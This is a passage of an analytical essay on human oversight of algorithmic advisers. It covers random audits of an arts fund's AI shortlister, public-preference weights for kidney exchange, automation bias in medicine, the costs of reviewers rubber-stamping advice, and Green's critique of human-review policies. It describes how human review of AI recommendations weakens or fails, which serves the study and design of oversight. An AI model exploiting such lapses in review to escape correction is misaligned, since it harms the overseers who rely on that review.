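These measures add variety, but they may not reveal what the software consistently overlooks, because it still chooses the unusual images. A random draw can reveal this. The fund could fill 45 places on a shortlist of 50 with the adviser's choices and draw the other five at random from the 950 proposals the adviser rejected. The panel should not know which proposals were drawn at random. Botto similarly hides which images come from a process that remixes its old work. If the panel likes the randomly drawn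 designs as much as the others, the adviser's selection is not improving the shortlist.

Five random places will go to few of the murals that were wrongly rejected, though. If 2 per cent of the rejected proposals deserved a wall, the draw would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The fund would need to combine several years of draws to find a small blind spot, but a large one should show up much sooner.

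### The thirteenth work

Botto works in 13-week periods, and in recent periods nobody has voted on the last work of each period. According to Botto's *Interstice*, a recap of the period that ended in March 2024, the taste model searches the millions of images Botto has ever made and picks the one with the strongest overall relationship to the period's 12 winners. BottoDAO adopted this rule after an earlier work chosen by the taste model was well received, and it keeps these works instead of auctioning them straight away. Botto's *Canonical Works* presents the change as a step towards greater autonomy for the artist.

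In that week the community influences the result only through its past choices. The method favours an image that fits the previous 12 winners, so it is poor at detecting when voters have grown tired of them. It also restores the influence of wealth, because voting points decided those 12 winners. A holder with many tokens therefore helps to determine the thirteenth, even if the training itself limits that holder's influence.

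The project could test the taste model by still holding a vote and keeping the result secret until the model had chosen. If voters ranked the model's choice near the bottom, BottoDAO would know that the model had stopped predicting their taste. A poor choice does little harm here because the community agreed to the experiment and the outcome is one picture among many. The same method is harder to defend when the choice affects somebody's health.

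### From public judgements to kidney weights

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but is not a medical match. A *kidney exchange* lets such pairs swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried using the public's judgements to break these ties.

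The researchers first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys should consider and four that it should not. The most popular attributes to consider were age, behaviour affecting health, and general health. They gave each of these two possible values: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people then chose who should get the kidney in each pair.

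To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ such that

chance that people choose i over j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Patient | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.036 |
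| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.003 |

The formula predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.236), but this does not mean that saving the first is four times as important. No one had compared two patients of one kind with three of another either, so Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of swaps with the highest total score from those that achieve that number.

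In five-year simulations, this program and the ordinary one both found matches for about 62 per cent of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight kinds of patient alike, but the new one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, so the public's answers mattered because of how they ranked the patients.

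The researchers' selections helped produce that order. Eighteen people thought having dependents should count, but the second survey left dependents out, so none of its 289 participants could favour a patient for having them. The first survey's instructions had also used age as an example, which probably made more people name it. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange without getting medical advice and involving patients, donors and hospital staff.

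### Asking the same people again

The weights also depend on a single survey, so they are useful only if people would give much the same answers on another day. Several of the same researchers later tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They asked people to make kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the choices, changing only the order of the patients and their details.

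In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the case. On three controversial cases, they departed from it 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five people never changed an answer. The unusual answers took longer on average than the usual ones, so haste does not seem to be the reason for the changes. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they considered the two patients almost equally deserving. This is a problem for a system that learns from choices, because close cases show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

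The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. The models of different people were trained on more data, which may have narrowed this gap. When a program answered the same questions by a fixed rule, models of its sessions agreed 89 per cent of the time. So imperfect models account for roughly half of the 20 per cent disagreement, and the rest suggests that people decide differently from day to day.

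In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The error rate of models trained on participants' own answers was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the most consistent group. For these 153 people, the error rate also rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was clear in three of four tests.

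Random inconsistency in people's answers matters less when the system consults more people. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group usually favour patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time at random. A then gets 57 per cent of the votes and still wins. The inconsistency makes a large group look more evenly divided than it is, but will rarely reverse the result. A reversal is more likely with a small panel, or with a system like the one at 412 Food Rescue, which builds a model of each participant and uses those models to cast all later votes.

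Asking each question three times helps here. Someone who gives their usual answer 85 per cent of the time will give it at least twice in three separate askings about 94 per cent of the time. This triples the work, so the fund should do it only for close cases. Boerstler and colleagues likewise consider one survey adequate when the answers are clear or the stakes are low, but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

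Software can also choose which questions to ask, favouring those whose answers it predicts will be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that how well this works depends on the software's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. If the software assumes that people always answer consistently, it may treat an answer someone gave while tired as settled and never ask again.

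### When a learned rule should expire

People sometimes change their minds for the better. In the 2025 study, the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are better evidence of what they value. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a system trained on the first session would have learned their preferences before they had finished forming them. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell which happened from choices alone, so the fund should also ask people for their reasons.

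Giving more weight to recent answers helps if people have changed their minds for good reasons, but makes matters worse if they have become careless. To tell lasting change from ordinary inconsistency, the fund could show panel members some cases they judged two years ago, then show them the same cases again a few weeks later. If members match their recent answers 85 per cent of the time but their old ones only 70 per cent, day-to-day variation alone does not explain the difference. The fund should then suspend the rules the adviser learned from the old answers until a panel has reviewed them.

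None of these studies tested an expiry date, and the kidney surveys lasted about two weeks, so they cannot show whether a rule stays good for one year or five. The fund would have to start with a guess, such as two years, and adjust it using the repeated cases. It should also record which cases each rule came from, because a rule can become outdated even if everyone's values stay the same.

Suppose a panel refuses ten designs in fluorescent paint because the paint fades within a year, and the adviser learns to reject fluorescent designs. A manufacturer then fixes the fading. The adviser still keeps such designs off the shortlist, so the panel never sees one and has no chance to object. Filling one place on the shortlist at random might eventually bring one back. If the adviser's rule had an expiry date, the fund would have to ask the panel about fluorescent paint again even if no such design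 were ever drawn.

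## Keeping reviewers from simply following the machine

Suppose the rule about fluorescent paint expires, and the adviser sends the next fluorescent design to the panel with a recommendation to refuse it. The members have 14 other cases to review, and they know that the adviser is usually right. If they refuse the design without properly considering it, the expiry date has achieved nothing. *Rubber-stamping* means approving a recommendation without forming one's own judgement, and the arts fund can calculate how much of it can happen before consulting the panel stops being worthwhile.

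### The cost of a rubber stamp

On the 300 difficult proposals, where the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, following it costs 96 on average and asking an independent panel that errs on 10 per cent of cases costs 84. A rubber-stamped review costs 156, which is 60 for the panel's time and 96 for the adviser's mistakes. If the panel rubber-stamps a share d of its reviews, the average cost is

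84 × (1 − d) + 156 × d = 84 + 72d

This is below 96 only if d is below 12 ÷ 72, or one in six. An independent review saves the fund 12 and a rubber-stamped one wastes 60, so it takes five independent reviews to offset one rubber-stamped review.

| Share of reviews rubber-stamped | Cost per difficult proposal | Cost of all 1,000 proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 33,600 |
| One in six | 96 | 37,200 |
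| One in three | 108 | 40,800 |
| Half | 120 | 44,400 |

Without a panel, the fund would pay 37,200. The panel can rubber-stamp a larger share of reviews before the fund loses money when the adviser is less reliable. If the adviser were right only half the time, the limit would be three reviews in eight.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they act on bad advice, and an *omission error* when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for invented patients, using software that sometimes displayed warnings. Each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software warned about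 that drug, and in others it warned about a safe drug instead.

| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Incorrect warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software. Even so, most students followed the false warnings, and they missed many more dangerous drugs than when they had no warnings. On these figures, such software can still reduce the number of missed drugs if it catches more than about 41 per cent of the dangerous ones, assuming that students would not check even less carefully with more reliable software.

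In the arts fund, a panel makes a commission error if it refuses a good mural because the adviser recommended refusal. It makes an omission error if it overlooks a damp wall because the adviser's briefing didn't mention it. Hiding the recommendation does not prevent omission errors, because a briefing headed "Issues to consider" suggests that there are no other issues.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed the researcher Alex Moehring about an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. Moehring's team attributes most of this to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites research suggesting that people should move about halfway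 towards outside advice but typically move only about 30 per cent of the way. A remedy that only makes a panel suspicious of the adviser could therefore lead it to ignore good advice instead.

### Why people follow

One reason reviewers follow the machine is that their attention drifts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists looked for breast cancer with AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the typical radiologist found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The radiologists also looked at those images less often and for less time. However, Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice.

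A suggestion can also become an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. It also reports that very experienced readers classified 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

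These results give a rough idea of how large d might be. If readers copy the suggestion in some readings, and the rest are equally accurate whether the suggestion is right or wrong, the gap between the two percentages is the share of readings that are copied. That share is 37 per cent for the very experienced readers and 60 per cent for the inexperienced ones, both well above the fund's limit of one in six. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since a run of ten correct suggestions is likely to make people trust a system. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people rely on a system more when they see its strengths before its weaknesses.

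Disagreeing with the adviser also takes more effort than ticking a box to agree, because the member has to find reasons and perhaps defend them in front of colleagues. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as a system's output becomes harder to check. For example, checking the adviser's claim that a design copies no existing mural would take a member an afternoon.

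Finally, *errors are rare* in a good system. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people monitor highly reliable systems less well. They catch more failures when a system fails more often, but still fewer than when they do the whole job themselves. The fund has an advantage because its panel reviews the difficult proposals, and the adviser is wrong on 40 per cent of those. If the panel reviewed all 1,000, the adviser would be wrong on only about 16 per cent, and members would get used to agreeing. The advantage depends on telling members that the adviser is often wrong about the cases they see.

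*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Most of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, or gave experts tasks unlike their own work. The other four all tested experts on their usual kind of task. In a clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the mammography results show that experts doing familiar work can still be vulnerable to automation bias.

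Growing agreement with a system is also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with it fell sharply and then levelled off. They might have been learning when to trust it, or have stopped checking its results. Follow-up scans supported the radiologists more often when they had found a clot the AI missed than when they had rejected one it reported. This suggests that they were still using their own judgement when they found clots, though that judgement was less reliable when they dismissed clots the AI had reported.

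### Why uncertain advice can do harm

Showing people an adviser's estimate can make them less accurate even when the estimate is openly uncertain, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

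The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, the average gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

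Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and also wrongly treated its estimate as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. For example, suppose one patient in five has a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, judges it harmless and puts the chance of disease at 10 per cent. The AI detects the same shadow and gives 50 per cent, which makes the odds of disease four times those of the average patient. If she treats this as new evidence, she will multiply her own odds of 1 to 9 by four and reach 31 per cent, which may be enough for her to order treatment. But if the AI's estimate reflects only the shadow she has already assessed, she should have stayed at 10 per cent.

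An adviser that escalates uncertain cases sends people the kind of estimate that did harm here. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. The fund already divides its proposals roughly this way. It should also leave the adviser's 60 per cent estimate out of the panel's papers and tell the panel only that the adviser often gets such cases wrong.

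Moehring also suggests training AI tools to look for things people do not notice. For murals, an adviser could check the weather records and the age of the plaster, and leave the panel to judge the picture.

### When people and AI do worse together

The radiology result fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different kinds of task, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

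On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance which would do better alone. It is still the right comparison for anyone who could choose to use only people or only AI.

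| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creation of open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative work rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative work and decisions is statistically significant. A committee choosing murals is making a decision, even though it concerns art, and combinations of people and AI did badly at decisions. They did relatively well at creative work, which includes an artist developing a design with an AI.

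The last two rows are more encouraging for the fund, whose panel is better than its adviser on the difficult proposals. In one study, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and an AI 73 per cent, but people who saw the AI's answers reached 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, an AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

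Their data cover experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they include little work with modern language models. As AI improves, more tasks may move into the category in which human-AI combinations lost the most. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language could worsen automation bias, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

A reanalysis of the same experiments suggests that their design also contributed to the poor results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the typical study lasted one session and gave participants no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such *outcome feedback*.

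| | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All experiments | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. No experiment randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the better results in studies with feedback may have other causes. The idea that feedback helps is still plausible, because people cannot learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong.

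The fund can give its panel this kind of feedback only on some questions. A photograph taken two years later will show whether the paint flaked, but nothing comparable will show whether the city should have honoured the mayor. Members who learn that the adviser is good at judging paint may then wrongly trust it about the mayor too.

### Moral choices

These experiments used questions with a right answer, or at least an agreed one, so they cannot show how far AI advice shifts moral choices. Automation bias is also hard to define for moral choices, because a member who follows the adviser about the mayor's portrait has not made an obvious mistake. The fund can still measure whether the advice changed her mind.

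*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which military cadets and members of the public identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, see a recommendation, and then confirm or change their answer. The researchers randomly vary whether the recommendation is correct, and tell participants that it comes from either an AI or a human analyst. The fund could adapt this by showing half of a large group a recommendation to accept the portrait and the other half a recommendation to refuse it. If 60 per cent of the first half and 45 per cent of the second then accepted the portrait, the recommendation would be determining the majority's verdict, whichever verdict is right.

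That influence would be worrying because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's moral verdicts can depend on wording. If the panel follows the adviser, an artist who words an application the right way could influence the decision without persuading any of the panel's members.

People may also follow advice selectively. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, examines this problem. A manager might accept a program's low score for an applicant with a foreign-sounding name but question the same score for one with a familiar name. Her overrides would make her look independent, so the fund should check which recommendations its panel overrides as well as how many.

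### Why a group is not automatically safer

Whether a panel of nine is safer than one reviewer depends on how many members think for themselves. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, the same rate as the panel in the cost calculation. The next table shows what happens if some members always vote as the adviser recommends.

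| Members who always follow the adviser | Adviser's mistakes that the panel corrects | Cost per difficult proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 84 |
| One | 81% | 87 |
| Two | 65% | 98 |
| Three | 42% | 117 |

With two followers, the panel already costs the fund more than the 96 it would cost to act on the adviser's recommendation. With three, the panel lets most of the adviser's mistakes through, even though six of its nine members judge independently. The followers do so much damage because they all make the same mistake, whereas independent members' mistakes partly cancel out.

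The table gives the fund another reason to collect private answers before the members talk to one another or see the recommendation.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested independent judgement using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding, with one in which a person and the AI judge the case separately. If the two disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice breaks the tie. Judging separately was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

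Using an independent tiebreaker worked better mainly because people are reluctant to abandon an opinion. When the AI's answer was right but differed from a person's own, that person adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, while a tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people defending their own opinion. Tiebreakers still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

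The advantage would be smaller for the fund. The alternative gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so it would gain only about 1.5 points with an adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also recombined old answers instead of running a live trial, so nobody yet knows whether tiebreakers would be as careful if they knew they were settling a dispute.

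A second panel would not be worth its cost here either. If the first panel and the adviser make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 42 per cent of the difficult proposals. Having a second panel settle these would add about 25 to the average cost, while reducing errors from 10 to 8.2 per cent would save only about 4. The fund should let the first panel judge without seeing the recommendation and accept its verdict. It can show members the adviser's reasons afterwards, in case those reasons include a fact the panel missed.

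### Prompts that force reflection

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can agree with it, for instance by making them wait or write down a reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites two studies whose titles claim that such designs reduce overreliance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists other proposals, including delaying the system's prediction, presenting arguments for alternative answers and showing the system's uncertainty.

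Displaying an AI's confidence may not help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. Uncertain estimates made the radiologists less accurate. Asking members to produce something themselves, such as the best reason for deciding the other way, seems more promising because it makes agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing.

Prompts take time, but the fund can afford some. Suppose asking members to write a reason raises the cost of a review from 60 to 66 and reduces rubber-stamping from 20 to 5 per cent of reviews. The average cost then falls from 98.4 to 93.6, just low enough to make the panel worth consulting. But if members learn to paste in the same sentence every time, the fund will pay the extra 6 per review for no benefit.

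### Planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a recommendation it knows is wrong. Lyell and colleagues used planted errors to measure automation bias, as Anthropic did when it showed dangerous commands to paid testers. Neither experiment tested whether planted errors make people more careful afterwards. The finding that people catch more failures when a system fails more often supports this idea only indirectly.

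Planted errors are still useful for estimating d. If a panel approves one recommendation in six without scrutiny and errs on 10 per cent of the rest, it will approve a quarter of the wrong recommendations it receives. A panel that approves more than a quarter costs the fund more than it saves. The fund could create planted errors by taking old proposals on which careful panels agreed and reversing the recommendation. These cases are easier than the usual referrals, so a panel that approves many of them is probably doing even worse on its ordinary work.

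The test is expensive on this scale, because forty planted cases would cost 2,400 in reviews and a perfectly independent panel saves the fund only 3,600 a year. The fund might test a new panel once instead of continuously, and tell members beforehand that some cases will be tests. It should also avoid planting too many errors, because people can turn against a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them.

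### Limits on workload

The evidence is mixed on whether people check a machine's suggestions less carefully when they are tired or busy. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *Bias in the Loop* cites research in which people anchored more strongly on a suggestion when they had less time. But Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made automation bias worse. Each interruption in their study was a single short task, so the result is weak evidence about how a panel would judge its fifteenth mural of the evening.

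Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, which is some evidence that repetition may make reviewers less careful. This supports limiting the number of cases per meeting, but it does not show what the limit should be. The fund could present cases in random order and check whether members agree with the adviser more often towards the end. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and giving them work that keeps up their own skills, but they do not test either idea.

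### Changes to the interface

Most experiments on oversight last about an hour, but real reviewers do the work for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors read conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five a week. By the sixth week, they described the work as repetitive and doubted that their comments had any effect.

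The researchers then made six changes, and the tutors worked with them for about three weeks. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could also save conversations for later, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. For the sixth change, the researchers adjusted the assistant once in response to the tutors' comments. Most tutors then felt more competent at the task, but they remained unsure whether their comments made any difference.

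The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot show that the changes caused the improvement. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A reviewer who enjoys choosing which conversations to read might skip the ones with serious mistakes.

The study also found problems that a better interface could not solve. The tutors had no shared standard for a good answer, and one noticed that he had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Someone responsible for the course had to decide what the assistant should do. The lecturer also chose not to feed the tutors' comments directly into the assistant until the team had checked their quality. This was a sensible precaution for the students, but for most of the term, reading every conversation carefully had no more effect on the assistant than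 skimming.

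## Giving human review real authority

Many governments promise human reviewers far more power than the statistics tutors had. They let an algorithm influence prison sentences or welfare payments on condition that a person can override it. That safeguard protects people only if reviewers override the right decisions and have the authority to make their overrides take effect.

### Green's argument

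In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) analysed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Officials with real discretion often reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. The documents that call for meaningful review never define it precisely. Several suggest that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

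Green also argues that promising human review does harm, because it makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the program's flaws and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, it needs to be reliable in the first place.

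Like other evidence, a score could change the sentence in some close cases without determining any sentence on its own, so the court's position is not quite the contradiction Green sees. But the court did not say how far judges should trust COMPAS, so even with its warning, each judge had to work that out.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons for thinking the algorithm is suitable and evidence that the planned human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan. For the arts fund, this would mean testing the panel and the adviser together before relying on either.

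This proposal asks for evidence only from agencies that adopt an algorithm, not from those that do not. If unaided officials already make serious mistakes, waiting for approval harms people too. How much that matters depends on how well officials use algorithms in practice and what their overrides achieve.

### When an override improves a decision

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects a mistake, and overriding a right one creates a mistake. If reviewers make n overrides and a share q of them are right, the number of correct decisions changes by

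n × q − n × (1 − q) = n × (2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is more than half. The same panel can meet that condition on some cases but not others. Suppose the fund's panel is wrong about 10 per cent of all proposals, and its mistakes are independent of the adviser's.

| | 300 difficult proposals | 700 easy proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's mistakes | 120 | 35 |
| Panel's overrides | 126 | 98 |
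| Share of overrides that are right | 86% | 32% |
| Mistakes after the panel's review | 30 | 70 |

On the easy proposals, a careful panel doubles the number of mistakes, because the adviser is right more often than the panel. A low override rate is therefore not a fault in itself. Green reports that under European and British data-protection guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A panel that overrode more recommendations on the easy proposals to satisfy this guidance would only make more mistakes.

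The one-half rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the unequal costs used earlier (400 for accepting a bad mural, 80 for refusing a good one), overturning an acceptance lowers the expected cost if it is right more than one time in six, while overturning a refusal has to be right more than five times in six. Child-protection agencies face a similar imbalance, because leaving a child with a violent parent is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

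### Child-protection screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on the child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough chance that the county will remove a child from home, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation. Staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

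*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff overrode 34 per cent of these mandatory labels. A software fault had miscalculated some scores, which let the researchers check whether staff noticed. Staff overrode 43 per cent of the labels that the correct scores would not have produced.

Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second, which supports the staff's choices.

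The evidence on the mandatory labels is weaker. Staff still investigated 57 per cent of the calls that the program had labelled by mistake. When they did override a label, the program may usually have calculated it correctly. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, only about a quarter of the overrides would have been of wrong labels. Some of the other overrides may still have been good decisions, because the caller may have told staff something missing from the county's records.

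De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the original records and had learned to do the job before the program existed. They wonder whether people hired later would do as well. If not, the county's human review could get worse over time even if nobody changed its rules. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites another study of the same program, which found that following its predictions alone would have led to racially biased decisions and that staff reduced the bias by overriding it.

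*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county that measured outcomes for 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five social workers. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of families. The program gave a score but no recommendation, so the trial has no override rate.

When teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent. The teams did not investigate more children overall, or more with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, since investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when teams had no score. The teams also wrote about siblings, custody and changes over time more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left the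 teams more time to think about the new report.

This is a good reply to the claim that officials cannot use algorithms well, and it is the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. However, the trial shows only the benefit of giving people an algorithm, because it compared people who had the score with people who did not. The algorithm did not decide cases alone for any group of children, so the trial does not directly show whether adding human judgement improves on the algorithm.

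Grimon and Mills estimated what the algorithm would have done alone, using assumptions that favoured it. People who had the algorithm's score still did slightly better across the realistic range of assumptions, but the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm to them.

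The trial also gives some evidence against making a high score binding. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above when they could. Requiring teams that could see the score to investigate every such child would therefore have achieved little more.

Officials who have no authority to override a score may change its inputs instead. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2021) reports that child-welfare caseworkers gamed an algorithm because they had no other way to use their discretion. One supervisor said that an assessment called CANS was "all about producing a good rate" so that foster parents could afford what a child needed. The caseworkers may have been right about the families, but such hidden overrides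 leave the agency with false records and no way to check who was right.

### Clerks, judges and recruiters

Human review can mean little when people cannot challenge the result, as in Polish job centres. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how, from 2014, the centres divided unemployed people into three groups after a computer-based interview. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the program classed about a third of them as lacking "employment potential", which excluded them from most forms of help. They could not appeal, and the government had not published how the scoring worked.

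Job centre clerks could change the program's result, but official figures showed that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The low rate alone does not prove that clerks approved results without checking them, but without appeals or published rules, hardly anyone outside the job centres could find out whether the program was accurate. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government agreed to scrap the program by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

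American judges override algorithms much more freely, often with poor results. In studies that Green reviews, judges frequently detained defendants whom a program had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

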